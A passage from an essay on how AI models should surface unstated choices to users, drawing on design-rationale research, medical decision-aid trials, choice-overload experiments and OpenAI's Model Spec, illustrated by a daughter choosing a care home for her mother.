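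An assistant can therefore leave the entry under "how much she would like living there" blank and explain why, which is better than making up a 7. It can also look for options that let the mother find out. Home B's trial month would hardly affect the scores in the table, but it would give her some experience of living there, which nobody can supply in advance.

These arguments support giving the daughter a chance to weigh the options, but they cannot establish that she would take it. She might read about both homes, pick whichever was listed first, and feel that she had decided carefully. The judges in *Montgomery* did not need to know how often patients do this, because they ultimately based the duty to inform on patients' dignity. How often users do it matters a great deal for an assistant, which may lay out choices many times a day for someone in a hurry. Finding out requires watching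 people decide, as researchers have done in trials of patient decision aids.

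## What happened when design teams wrote down options and criteria

Designers have probably tried harder than anyone else to document their own choices. From 1970 onwards, researchers persuaded planners, architects and programmers to write down issues, options and criteria as they worked, but most of them gave it up. Their experience applies only indirectly to assistants, because a design team has to write its own rationale, while an assistant can write one for its user. So it matters whether the teams gave up because writing was too much work or because they got little out of the result.

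The evidence is limited to a few small studies, some classroom experience, and reports from people who built the tools. *Design rationale* (2008), which surveys more than thirty years of research, reports that many projects, if not most, had little or no empirical evaluation.

### Fifteen minutes on a gas jet

Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997) took one of the closest looks at a team using QOC in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*. They spent about twenty minutes teaching the notation to about twelve software designers from one company, using house shelves as the example. The options were open or glass-fronted shelves, and the criteria included easy access and safety from climbing children. The group then had fifteen minutes to rough out a safety device for a gas jet that must not cause explosions. One designer wrote on a whiteboard while the others called out ideas.

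The teams talked about the notation more than anything else. It was the subject of 31% of the speech segments, compared with 29% for requirements such as safety and cost and 24% for alternative designs. Only 2% were about the people who would use the device.

Much of the trouble was in deciding how to classify ideas. The group debated whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion, and it could reasonably be either. Somebody pointed out that a year of software work might not be worth it for a contract of this size. The point was clear but hard to write as a criterion, so the group settled on "low development costs", which left out the comparison with the contract.

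The diagram did help in places. Thinking about a software solution led someone to notice the risk of transient memory faults, which became a criterion against software. With "software only" and "hardware only" side by side on the board, the group also came up with a third option that combined the two, although they thought it was a "bit of a cop out".

But they never got beyond a single question, how to design the gas jet's safety, which came from the brief. Only 3% of the remarks in which they applied the notation concerned questions. The most damaging mistake in the care-home example was failing to ask what "near" meant, and nothing in this session suggests that QOC prompts people to ask such things. One designer complained afterwards that you can't find relevant criteria if you don't know what the questions are.

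At the end, six designers rated QOC on a scale from 1 to 7. It averaged 5 for being easy to learn and 3 for usefulness in their field. They gave their own diagram an average of only 2.2 for including the relevant options and criteria. Eight months later, Sutcliffe and Ryan heard back from seven of the group. None had used QOC since, and none expected to. Five said they had had no opportunity. Most of the group's work was on new versions of existing software, which seldom needed a new design.

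These numbers are weak evidence. They come from one group of beginners who had less time for the problem than for the lesson, and no manager encouraged them to carry on. No other group worked on the gas jet without QOC, so we don't know whether the notation made the design better or worse. Sutcliffe and Ryan suspect that the designers talked about the method so much because it was new to them.

The students in Jørgensen and Aboulafia's class viewed QOC more favourably. Sutcliffe and Ryan report that the students could generally make good use of it and found it very useful for organising and documenting a design, but less useful for communication and reflection. This is a mixed result for an assistant's user, who wants to think about a choice and has little interest in documenting it.

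### Problems that suited the notation

QOC needs a lot of attention even though it has only three kinds of entry. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005) describes four tasks that beginners have to do at once. They must separate ideas that were stated together, decide whether each is a question, an option or a criterion, give it a short name, and link it to the rest.

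Suppose the daughter says, "I'd like her close to me, but not if they're always using agency staff." To enter this in a diagram, she would have to list nearness and staffing as separate criteria. The diagram has no obvious place for the "not if", so it would lose her quite precise point about how the two interact.

*Graphical Argumentation and Design Cognition* (1997), by Buckingham Shum, MacLean, Bellotti and Hammond, brings together three studies of QOC. In some sessions, pairs of software designers, some professionals and some students, wrote out their reasoning on paper. QOC helped most when the designers were exploring a problem they understood poorly, but distracted them when the problem was already well constrained and they only had to evaluate the possibilities. Two of the four researchers had helped invent QOC, which makes their finding that it could distract designers more credible.

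Designers who understand a problem well already know what they would put in a grid of options and criteria, so they spend time filling it in and learn nothing new. Whether a problem is well understood depends on who has it. A social worker who places residents every week could choose between Home A and Home B without a table, but the daughter, who has never visited a care home, might find several things in the table that she had not thought of.

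A second difficulty appeared with designers who were developing one complex solution in depth. Buckingham Shum (1995), in *Analysing the Usability of a Design Rationale Notation*, suggests that a method based on separate, competing options is unsuited to this way of working. An architect who moves a staircase, for example, is still revising the same design. Each small change depends on earlier ones, so the designer may never have two finished alternatives to compare.

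A lot of work with assistants is also depth-first. Somebody who has spent an hour on one program wants the next part to fit what is already there, and would find three other architectures an interruption. Once the daughter has chosen Home A and is arranging the move, she needs a date and a van. The study found that the notation fit the work poorly, but the designers may still have had a use for alternatives. A person who has followed one idea for an hour may well have missed a better one near the start. The finding matters for when an assistant brings up a rival option, which in depth-first work is least disruptive before the person starts developing one idea in detail.

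### Recording stopped when drawing began

Timing also explains a failure that Fischer, Lemke and colleagues met repeatedly at the University of Colorado and describe in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991). They used a variant of IBIS called PHI, short for Procedural Hierarchy of Issues. Its inventor, Raymond McCall, had noticed that IBIS records only the questions people debate, even though questions nobody debates can still decide the outcome. In the paper's kitchen example, one such question is the size of the family, which affects where everything should go. PHI therefore counts every design question as an issue, including those that researchers on AI assistants would now call unstated choices.

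In 1985, McCall asked two classes of about twenty students to record their rationale in PHI while they designed a shopping centre. They did so without trouble until they began to draw the buildings, when it became practically impossible to get them to continue. To check that McCall's own teaching was not the cause, two other students, who did not know what the researchers expected, documented a housing project in a class run by a well-known architect. They filled 175 pages on the work of a five-person group, but these records also stopped soon after the drawing started, because the designers became unable or unwilling to talk.

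McCall then filmed students thinking aloud as they designed, and found that one student's drawings and sentences matched the structure of PHI well. The student had insisted that he couldn't think in PHI while designing, and was very surprised to see from the tapes that he had been doing so.

Fischer and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Donald Schön's account of professional skill. Designers alternate between acting, when they are too absorbed to watch themselves, and reflecting, when something surprises them. Reflection is useful only while it can still change the action. If reading or writing an argument takes longer than that, the designer loses the thread. This explanation fits the videotapes, but it came after the failures, and simpler explanations would also fit, such as the students having a deadline.

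The researchers' first remedy was to have the design students raise an issue before every step of construction, debate it, and turn the answer into the next step. This did not work, and it is roughly what an assistant would do if it asked for approval before each action.

Their second remedy was JANUS, a program for designing kitchens. The user places sinks, stoves and refrigerators on a floor plan, and the program checks each change against a set of rules. If the distances between the three add up to more than 23 feet, for example, a short message appears. Clicking on it opens the arguments for and against the rule. Users can skip the arguments, and those curious enough to read them already have the layout that broke the rule in front of them.

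Informal tests with users from beginners to experts had mixed results. Novices learned from the messages, and one man took the warning about stoves near doors seriously because small children were always running through his kitchen. But people often ignored the messages while they were working. One said she could attend to only one thing at a time and preferred to finish part of the design before asking for all the criticism together. Others already knew the rule. On the questionnaire, everyone said the criticism had been a helpful reminder.

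Working from the drawing also helps designers see which issues matter. Students who discussed issues in the abstract wasted time on ones that hardly affected the design, because they couldn't see what difference an answer would make. Architects call this "talkitecture". Unlike the students, an assistant can draft the result both ways and compare. If the shortlist is the same whether the fee counts for a lot or a little, the daughter doesn't need to hear about the fee.

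### Who writes and who benefits

The most common obstacle was the labour of recording the reasoning in a usable form without disrupting the design work. Researchers call this the capture problem. It would be easy to film every meeting, but hardly anyone could find anything in the videos afterwards.

Fischer and colleagues report that between 1970 and 1980, generally well-funded projects tried IBIS at the United Nations, the Commission of the European Communities, the West German parliament and two German federal offices. None got past the pilot stage. Each time, the people involved judged that the system somehow failed to serve the task they had built it for.

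A PHI program in Heidelberg had one striking success. An American physician, hired to test it full time, produced the equivalent of 500 single-spaced pages on health care policy in eleven weeks, and felt that no other method would have got him that far. However, his job was to produce the record itself. For people who were trying to design something else, keeping a record was extra work, and many decided that it wasn't worth the effort.

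Grudin, in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, found that software for groups disappoints partly because the people who benefit are often not the ones who have to do the additional work. Design rationale is an extreme case, because the person who benefits may be a maintenance programmer who joins the company years later. Buckingham Shum and colleagues concluded that a record must have some immediate value to its writers, since no designer will keep a careful one purely for a stranger.

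Their solution, Dialogue Mapping, gives the writing to a trained specialist, who listens to a meeting and builds an IBIS map on a shared screen while the others talk. The software began as gIBIS, a research prototype of the late 1980s. It then became a commercial product called QuestMap, which had a few long-running users before it left the market, and later a free tool called Compendium.

By 2005, people had used Compendium on more than 100 projects over ten years. In one, a company assessing its risks from the year 2000 computer bug worked through a prepared set of questions with its own experts, and the software turned the answers into diagrams and a specification. Recording the answers was useful immediately because the company needed those documents anyway. In a NASA project, a science team on Earth used maps linked to video to find out why the crew in a Mars mission exercise had made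 its decisions.

Buckingham Shum and colleagues report that mapping a discussion on screen slows a meeting down, often to its benefit. A challenge to an idea on the screen feels less personal than a challenge to the colleague who proposed it. After a while, people become unhappy if the mapper leaves out something they said, because a recorded point is harder to ignore when the group decides.

These reports are encouraging, but they come from people with a stake in the method. The people who developed the tools wrote the chapter, and they acknowledge that much of the evidence is anecdotal and comes from practitioners who don't write research papers. They also say that not everyone who takes the two-day course goes on to use the method. Teams that tried Compendium and dropped it had little reason to send in a case study. The reports do show that groups can work this way for years when someone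 skilled does the writing, which the gas-jet session could not have shown.

The benefits of Dialogue Mapping in these meetings came largely from people seeing their own views on the screen and correcting them. This evidence reasonably applies to an AI assistant that writes out a user's half-formed reasons, but much less to one that invents the options and criteria itself, because that assistant isn't recording anyone's contribution.

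### What later designers wanted to know

Even if recording design decisions took no effort, people would still have to read the records. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, Karsenty (1996) studied designers who had to reuse an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem, with documents that described the solution and the reasons for it. According to Sutcliffe and Ryan's summary, the documents answered 41% of the designers' questions, including questions about why their predecessors had decided something and what else had been possible. Many of the unanswered questions concerned how the design worked and how its parts fit together.

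In *Preserving Knowledge in Design Projects* (1993), Herbsleb and Kuwana examined the questions designers asked each other in real meetings. The designers mostly asked what the software was supposed to do and seldom asked about the reasons behind a decision.

The two results are compatible because the designers were in different situations. Karsenty's designers had to adapt somebody else's work, so they needed to know which features they could safely change. People in a running project can often remember the reasons for a decision or were present when it was made. Designers in both studies wanted more than reasons, and for most purposes they would have needed a good description of the design first. The daughter may also want to know what a week at Home A is like before she asks why the assistant preferred it.

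An assistant's user makes the request but isn't present when the assistant makes its choices, so she doesn't know the reasons for them. That gives her more cause to ask than a designer in a meeting. If people rarely ask "why", that is weak evidence that they don't need the answer, especially if they don't know that anyone made a choice.

### When a machine writes the rationale

A language model removes most of the work that discouraged designers. It can split a rambling remark into options and criteria, then name and link them while the user does something else. *GADR* (2026) presents a tool that gathers records of software architecture decisions from meeting transcripts, so no one has to stop drawing to take notes. This also reduces Grudin's mismatch between effort and benefit, because no one has to do unrewarded work for a stranger.

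*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the arguments of five models with those of human experts on 100 architecture problems from programmers' forums. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They gave 63–72% of the experts' arguments, but only about 27% of the models' arguments matched one of the experts'. At those rates, for a problem where an expert gave three reasons, a model would give two of them along with about five others.

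Zhou and colleagues judged about two thirds of the extra arguments, those the experts had not mentioned, to be helpful and 1.6–3.2% to be potentially misleading. Part of the mismatch may also arise because people answering a question on a forum write down only the reasons that seem worth typing. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but it is less clear that they write less, and a list of seven arguments takes longer to read than a list of three even if all of them are correct.

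The first burden that remains is therefore reading, and it may grow. When designers had to write every criterion by hand, the effort kept the diagram short, but a model can easily add more criteria for the user to read.

The second is judging whether the list is any good. In November 2026, *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* reported a test in which a system received the original briefs for ten decisions recorded by the developers of Semantic Kernel, a software library, and generated alternatives. Another model then compared these with the alternatives in the developers' records. The two lists partly overlapped in two of the ten cases and did not overlap in the other eight. The system's options may have been as sensible as the developers', or better, but someone who saw only its list would have formed quite a different idea of the available options.

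People who write their own list know something about its faults. The gas-jet designers gave their diagram 2.2 out of 7 because they knew they had put it together in a hurry. If an assistant presented the same diagram, neatly laid out, users would see no sign of that haste.

Users may also lose something when an assistant does the classifying for them. Buckingham Shum and his co-authors argued in 1997 that the overhead of such tools is unsurprising, because people come to understand a subject more deeply by working out distinctions. If they are right, the daughter who separates "close to me" from "close to her friends" gets more from the effort than from the finished table. None of these studies compared people who built a rationale with people who were given one, so the size of the loss is unknown. The same effort also drove most designers away, and people who won't do the work get little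 of its benefit.

Premature commitment, or settling on a structure before the problem is clear, is the drawback that an assistant could make worse. Even when people wrote down the options themselves, Sutcliffe and Ryan thought that QOC had kept the group on the broad contrast between software and hardware and inhibited more detailed reasoning. Once those two options were on the board, the group kept framing the discussion around them. An assistant can list a complete set of options within seconds of the request, before the user has had a chance to think of any.

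Some research suggests that AI tools can increase design fixation, the tendency to stick unconsciously to a limited set of ideas. *Inkspire* (2025) describes an experiment in which people created a concept for a chatbot's avatar. Those who used an image generator fixated more than those who used an image search engine or worked unaided, and they produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. *FocusGen* (2026) cites a finding by Doshi and Hauser that access to a language model improved individuals' creative work but made different people's ideas more alike.

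Choosing a care home differs from drawing an avatar in that originality has no value in itself. But both tasks suffer if the first plausible candidates keep people from considering others, and a reply with two homes and three criteria could have that effect just as a reply with one home does. *Inkspire* tries to prevent this by showing designers AI-generated images in a rougher, lower-resolution form, in the hope that unfinished pictures will encourage new ideas. For the daughter, the assistant might similarly begin by saying that some homes are near her and others near her mother's friends, before it shows any names or scores.

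## Trials of decision aids and studies of too much choice

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for someone facing a choice about treatment or screening. It states the decision, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps the patient work out which of these matter to her. It is much like a QOC diagram for which the patient supplies the weights, except that she only has to read the options and criteria, which the designers who gave up on QOC had to write down themselves. Researchers have tested decision aids far more thoroughly than QOC.

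### What patients gain

The largest collection of these tests is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by Stacey and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. It covers 209 randomised trials on 71 decisions, such as whether to have a joint replaced or be screened for prostate cancer, with 107,698 participants in total. Each trial compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of clinical guidelines or nothing.

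| Outcome | With an aid, compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Choice that fits the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about one's values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
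| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret | no difference | 22 |
| Length of consultation, aid used beforehand | no difference | 5 |
| Length of consultation, aid used during it | 1.5 minutes longer | 8 |

The scores for feeling uninformed and unclear come from a questionnaire on decisional conflict, or how torn and unsure people feel about a choice. Patients usually know whether they have received an aid, and some may say they feel clearer because they think they should. This is less likely to inflate scores on a knowledge test. Stacey and colleagues rate the evidence on knowledge as high-certainty, and the 104 trials they added since the previous version of the review found effects in the same direction as the older trials.

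The reviewers rate the evidence on the match between values and choice as less certain, at moderate certainty. If 30 in 100 patients made an informed choice that fit their values under usual care, the review's ratio implies that 52 or 53 would do so with an aid. Some of that gain may be the gain in knowledge counted again, because the measure requires the patient to be informed.

The arguments about autonomy did not settle whether people would weigh their options if given the chance. These results suggest that many would, at least when their health is at stake, since fewer patients left the decision to the clinician.

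Regret was equal in the two groups, which suggests that learning about the alternatives did not make patients regret their choices more. But it is weak evidence that the two groups chose equally well, because a patient who never heard of an alternative cannot regret passing it up.

Better knowledge may not change what people do, either. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, which combines earlier reviews, found that decision aids more than tripled the odds of understanding cancer risks and the benefits of screening. They had no clear effect on whether people went for screening (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.13). A well-informed person can reasonably decline screening, so this result doesn't mean the aids failed. But a company that judged its assistant only by what users chose might see no benefit in showing them the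 options.

### A choice between two treatments

*Impact of a Digital Decision Aid* reports a randomised trial with Chinese-speaking people in Hong Kong who had to choose between two psychological treatments for depression, one face to face and the other a guided internet programme. As with the care homes, neither option is plainly better, and a person's circumstances may matter as much as the medical evidence.

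The researchers randomly assigned people to a digital decision aid or a control group, and measured their decisional conflict before and after. Conflict fell in both groups, so a study without a control group would have overstated the aid's effect. It fell significantly further in the group that used the aid, and the difference was medium-sized by statistical convention. Aid users also had 2.27 times the odds of having reached one of the last three stages on a scale of progress towards a decision. They were no more satisfied with the decision than the control group.

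The aid made a significant difference to three of the questionnaire's five parts: how informed people felt, how supported they felt, and how good they thought their decision was. It made no significant difference to how certain they were or how clear they were about their values. This fits Villiger's account of hard choices, in which more facts cannot supply a priority that the person has yet to form. The trial may also have been too small to detect a difference. It had only about 140 people and could easily have missed an improvement in clarity about values as large as the average that Stacey and colleagues found.

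Other aids have had larger effects. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* cites a trial in which newly diagnosed men's conflict scores fell from 53 to 31 out of 100 with an aid, and rose from 49 to 52 with the usual information. The format may matter too. *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that aids for cancer patients have had inconsistent effects depending on whether they were delivered by telephone, brochure or web. So a good result for a brochure is only a rough guide to how well the same content would work in a chat window.

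### Six jams or twenty-four

A decision aid typically compares a few treatments, but an assistant can list thirty care homes. Psychologists have studied whether a long list can be worse than a short one, a problem they call choice overload.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either six or 24 exotic jams in an upscale Californian grocery store. Everyone who came up to the table received a coupon for a dollar off. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024), 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. Of those who stopped, 3% bought a jam after seeing 24 and 30% after seeing six. That is about 18 buyers per 1,000 passers-by with the large display and 120 with the small one.

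Iyengar and Lepper also let people choose one chocolate from six or from 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating, and they rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those with six. Among students offered an optional essay, 74% of those given six topics handed one in, compared with 60% of those given 30.

Later attempts to repeat these results mostly failed. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) describe a jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket that found no harm from the larger display. Attempts with chocolates and jelly beans also failed to find overload. They pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants, in which the small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. The mean difference in outcomes between small and large sets was 0.02 standard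 deviations, which is practically zero. Published articles were more likely than unpublished manuscripts to report overload, so the journals alone gave an exaggerated picture.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, used 99 observations covering 7,202 people. Unlike Scheibehenne and colleagues, they found a significant overall effect once they accounted for the conditions in each experiment. The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because if long lists hurt some people and help others, the average effect can be close to zero even when list length matters to nearly everyone. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found more variation between experiments than chance would explain, although they could not identify any condition that reliably produced overload.

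### When more options do harm

Chernev and colleagues found that overload is more likely when people are unsure what they want, the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, or people want to spend as little effort as possible. All four conditions could apply to the daughter, who has never chosen a care home and may be using an assistant to save effort.

Whether people had clear preferences made a large difference in one of Chernev's earlier experiments, which offered them four chocolates or 16. People who already had an ideal chocolate in mind were about a third of a standard deviation more attached to their choice when they picked from 16 rather than four. People with no ideal in mind were about seven tenths of a standard deviation less attached. This suggests that an assistant should find out what a user cares about before giving her a long list, although a user who knows exactly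 what she wants can look for it in the list.

Options are hard to compare when each has a feature that the others lack. If Home A has a garden and Home B offers a trial month, it is hard to weigh the garden against the trial month. With ten homes, each described by its own best feature, every comparison would involve a new trade-off. Rating every home on the same criteria, as QOC does, removes some of this difficulty.

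But the criteria also add to the load. In experiments included in Scheibehenne and colleagues' analysis, Greifeneder and colleagues offered people six or 30 pencils. The number of pencils hardly affected satisfaction when the descriptions covered one attribute, but when they covered six, people offered 30 pencils were 0.81 standard deviations less satisfied. With MP3 players, the larger set did slightly better when there were four attributes and clearly worse when there were nine. Each comparison involved 50 to 80 people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the same pattern appeared with both products. It counts against tools such as *CritLens* that draft a long list of subcriteria.

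Choosing can also be harder when people are rushed or have to justify their choice. In one small experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates were less satisfied than people who chose from six, but only if the experimenters had made them feel rushed. In another, people who knew they would have to defend their decision were less likely to choose a charity when they had more to choose from. The daughter might have to defend her choice of home to her brother, so clear reasons could help her more than a longer list of homes.

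How the options are arranged also matters, judging by the 49 studies that Misuraca and colleagues reviewed. Sorting a large set into groups reduced overload, and labels like "A" and "B" worked as well as meaningful ones. People were more satisfied when they saw a small set before a large one than after it. With highly varied sets, they were more willing to choose when the information came attribute by attribute instead of option by option. These findings favour a reply that starts with the criteria and a few homes and offers the rest on request.

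### How many is too many

Zhang and Xu (2021) argue in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the position of the peak depends on the person and the situation. This would explain why experiments have contradicted each other. If the peak is at 12 options, an experiment that compares six with 24 might find no difference, although both groups would have been happier with 12. If the participants know the products well, the peak might be at 30, and the same experiment would find that more is better. For beginners it might be at five, and the experimenters would report overload. Zhang and Xu show mathematically and in simulations that the published experiments are likely to disagree as they do only if there is a peak and its position varies.

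Long, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, found such a peak in a field experiment with 1.6 million customers of an online retailer. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* identifies the retailer as Alibaba and explains the method. Whenever a customer asked a seller about a product and did not buy anything within five minutes, the system sent a message that showed this product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. Customers were most likely to buy when they saw two products. Sales fell when they saw three or four, and fell more steeply for expensive items.

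Long and colleagues attribute 64% of the fall to customers who never clicked on a product. These customers looked at the message and decided not to start, rather than comparing the options and giving up. Adding a fourth home to an assistant's answer may likewise put the daughter off before she reads about the first. However, the customers had not asked for the message, whereas the daughter has asked a question and is waiting for the answer. Also, the experiment measured sales rather than the quality of decisions, and a customer who buys nothing may have made a good decision.

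The peak can also come at a much larger number of options. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025) offered 652 people, mostly young adults, one, four or 16 mental health exercises, which they could try or decline. Compared with people offered one exercise, those offered several had three to four times the odds of trying one and were more satisfied with their decision. Offering 16 did no worse than offering four. Anxious participants rated their exercise more highly when they had picked it from the largest set, although the researchers had expected them to cope badly with 16.

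This is some of the more direct evidence against replying with a single option, since most overload experiments compare a short list with a long one without testing a single option. But the stakes were low, because the session took under half an hour and anyone who disliked an exercise lost only a few minutes.

Zhang and Xu's explanation, a moving peak, can account for both the two products and the 16 exercises. This flexibility is also a weakness, because nobody can tell where the peak lies for care homes without measuring it.

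Making a list easier to use may not lead to better choices. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, tracked people's eyes and brain activity while they picked a poster from sets of 6 to 24. In one experiment, 17 people chose either from posters they had rated highly or from ones they had rated poorly. With the highly rated sets, they decided faster (5.9 seconds instead of 7.4) and looked at a smaller share of the posters (69% instead of 81%), but their choices were further from their own favourite in the set. In a second experiment, 28 people chose faster, but no better, from sets built around posters they had bookmarked earlier.

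Seo and colleagues conclude that people take the chance to save effort when a choice is easier. The first experiment makes the harm from this look larger than it is, because the ratings in the attractive sets were more spread out, so a careless pick lost more points there. People may also take more care when choosing a home for their mother than when choosing a poster. Still, an assistant that says it has removed the bad homes gives its user a reason to look less closely at the rest.

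### From one leaflet to dozens of choices

For a consequential choice, the medical trials and the overload experiments support much the same reply from an assistant, one that compares perhaps two to four options on the same few criteria and lets the user say which criteria matter most. The trials also suggest that people learn a lot from such a comparison relative to the time they spend reading it.

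The trials of decision aids did not test whether an assistant could write the comparison. Clinicians and researchers prepare a decision aid from published evidence, check it, and give the same text to thousands of patients. An assistant would write its aid in seconds for one family, and nobody would check it before the daughter read it. The large gains in knowledge are therefore a reason for caution, because people who learn a good deal from a well-made comparison will probably learn false things just as readily from one that misstates the staffing at Home B. Many patients also discuss the aid with a doctor who can correct a misunderstanding, but the daughter may not talk to anyone else before she decides.

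The baseline also differs, because usual care often leaves patients with scattered information, whereas an assistant can search widely and give a firm recommendation with reasons. The trials therefore don't show how much the daughter would gain from seeing Home B next to a well-argued case for Home A.

The other obstacle is the number of choices. Adding a minute and a half to a consultation is a small burden when the patient has one decision to make. If an assistant laid out 40 choices during a programming task and each took that long, the user would spend an hour on them. She would also be in the same position as the hurried chocolate buyers, whom extra options harmed most.

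Medicine avoids this problem because somebody decides in advance which decisions deserve an aid. An assistant has to recognise them during the task, and it can't always tell which decisions matter to the people affected. Misuraca and colleagues describe a 1976 study by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin in which nursing home residents could decide when to watch a film or how to arrange the furniture in their rooms, and their psychological and physical well-being improved. An assistant comparing homes for the daughter might well leave out whether residents can move their own furniture, because it seems trivial next to fees and staffing.

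## What developers prescribe, assistants do and users ask for

Developers of AI assistants also partly decide in advance which choices to put to the user, by training models to ask about some things, state their assumptions about others and settle the rest alone. OpenAI publishes its instructions on this in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces as a formal framework for model behaviour. The framework is partly a target, and OpenAI does not claim that its models already meet it. Assistants may therefore behave differently from what the rules prescribe, and users may want something different from both.

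### What OpenAI prescribes for open questions

The edition of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025 has a section on requests that leave something open. The assistant may combine four responses:

- It can ask for clarification, either straight away or after it has gathered information and sketched some candidate plans.
- It can state its assumptions or ask the user to confirm them.
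- It can make an informed guess, or act cautiously so that a mistake does little lasting harm.
- It can explain what further information would improve the answer.

The list includes deciding silently, disclosing and asking, which are three of the four courses open to the assistant that was looking for a care home. It does not include the fourth, a recommendation with alternatives and criteria, although the candidate plans come close.

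To choose among these responses, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the nuisance of a question, and look for the answer in the conversation, in files or on the web before asking the user. It should normally make an attempt and mention what would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear. For example, if somebody asks about popular colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another one. OpenAI counts asking "New York or Minnesota?" first as a violation. But if somebody asks for the Giants' roster, the assistant should ask which team, unless it remembers that this user supports San Francisco.

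An assistant can disclose a choice even when its reply can't include conversation. In another example, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript and nothing else in the reply. The assistant guesses where the program will run and states the guess in a code comment.

These examples are easier than the care home case. The person asking about Rochester knows which one she means and will notice at once if the answer is about the wrong one. The daughter may not have thought about whom the home should be near, and a paragraph about Home A's garden would not prompt her to. A wrong assumption does more harm when nobody notices it, so the assistant has more reason to state an assumption that the answer itself would not reveal.

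The section is also only a "guideline", the weakest of the Spec's five levels of authority, so context alone can override it. A user who seems to be in a hurry may get fewer questions without having asked for fewer. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells the assistant to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users have goals much like those of an average, reasonable person. That assumption works well for ordering a shopping list but doesn't help when reasonable people differ, as they do about where an elderly parent should live.

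For longer tasks, OpenAI requires a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between user and assistant about what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In the Spec's example, a user tells the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant replies with a short list of assumptions the user never mentioned, including non-stop flights, a $4,000 spending limit and a 24-hour deadline for all the reservations. The user can then correct them. However, the list doesn't mention how much cheaper a flight with one stop would be, so the user has little reason to object to non-stop flights.

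OpenAI also warns against making the scope too narrow, because people who have to confirm every trivial action may get used to confirming everything. The judges in *Montgomery* had a similar worry about consent forms.

### Honesty, and what a business may leave out

The Spec's section on honesty goes further. Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counts as lying by omission, and the assistant should volunteer anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". This standard is close to the first half of the materiality test in *Montgomery*. If there is a lot to disclose, the assistant should summarise the main points and give details on request.

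Under this rule, the assistant should tell the daughter that it searched only within fifteen minutes of her house. It is less clear that it has to tell her about Home B. Finding the home and leaving it out to avoid an argument would be withholding, but if the assistant never searched in the mother's town, it has nothing to withhold, even though the daughter is just as badly informed. A duty of honesty applies to what the assistant knows, but many unstated choices determine what it finds out.

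The duty is also a default that the business running the assistant can explicitly override. In one example, a shop tells its assistant not to mention other shops' products, so when a customer asks for one, the assistant may decline and offer the shop's own. By the same reasoning, a chain of care homes could run an assistant that mentions only its own homes. OpenAI notes that misleading people with its models' output may break its usage policies, but merely promoting one's own goods is ordinary commerce.

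OpenAI holds its models to a different standard when its own revenue is at stake. When a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, the recommended reply summarises both plans, then suggests that the free one may well be enough for quick coding hints and polishing emails. This reply recommends an option, shows the alternative and gives the criteria. It lays out the choice because OpenAI has a conflict of interest, and a care-home chain with its own assistant has the same conflict. The chain could answer that its customers know whose assistant they are using and can look elsewhere. In the model by Banchio and colleagues, that protects users only if they have a fair idea of how good the hidden options are.

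### Predicting a decision and making it

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new edition arranges its guidance around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

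In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new edition with the old one and quotes a passage that bears on unstated choices. In the passage, OpenAI describes two dangers. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in situations its users did not foresee, but a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to bring up overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, without treating its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

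This rule applies to the weights in a decision table. Suppose an assistant has talked to the daughter for a year and estimates, quite accurately, that she would give nearness a weight of 0.5. It could show her the estimate and ask whether it seems right. If it ranks the homes with that number without telling her, it has treated its prediction as her decision. Villiger's argument about hard choices supports the same conclusion.

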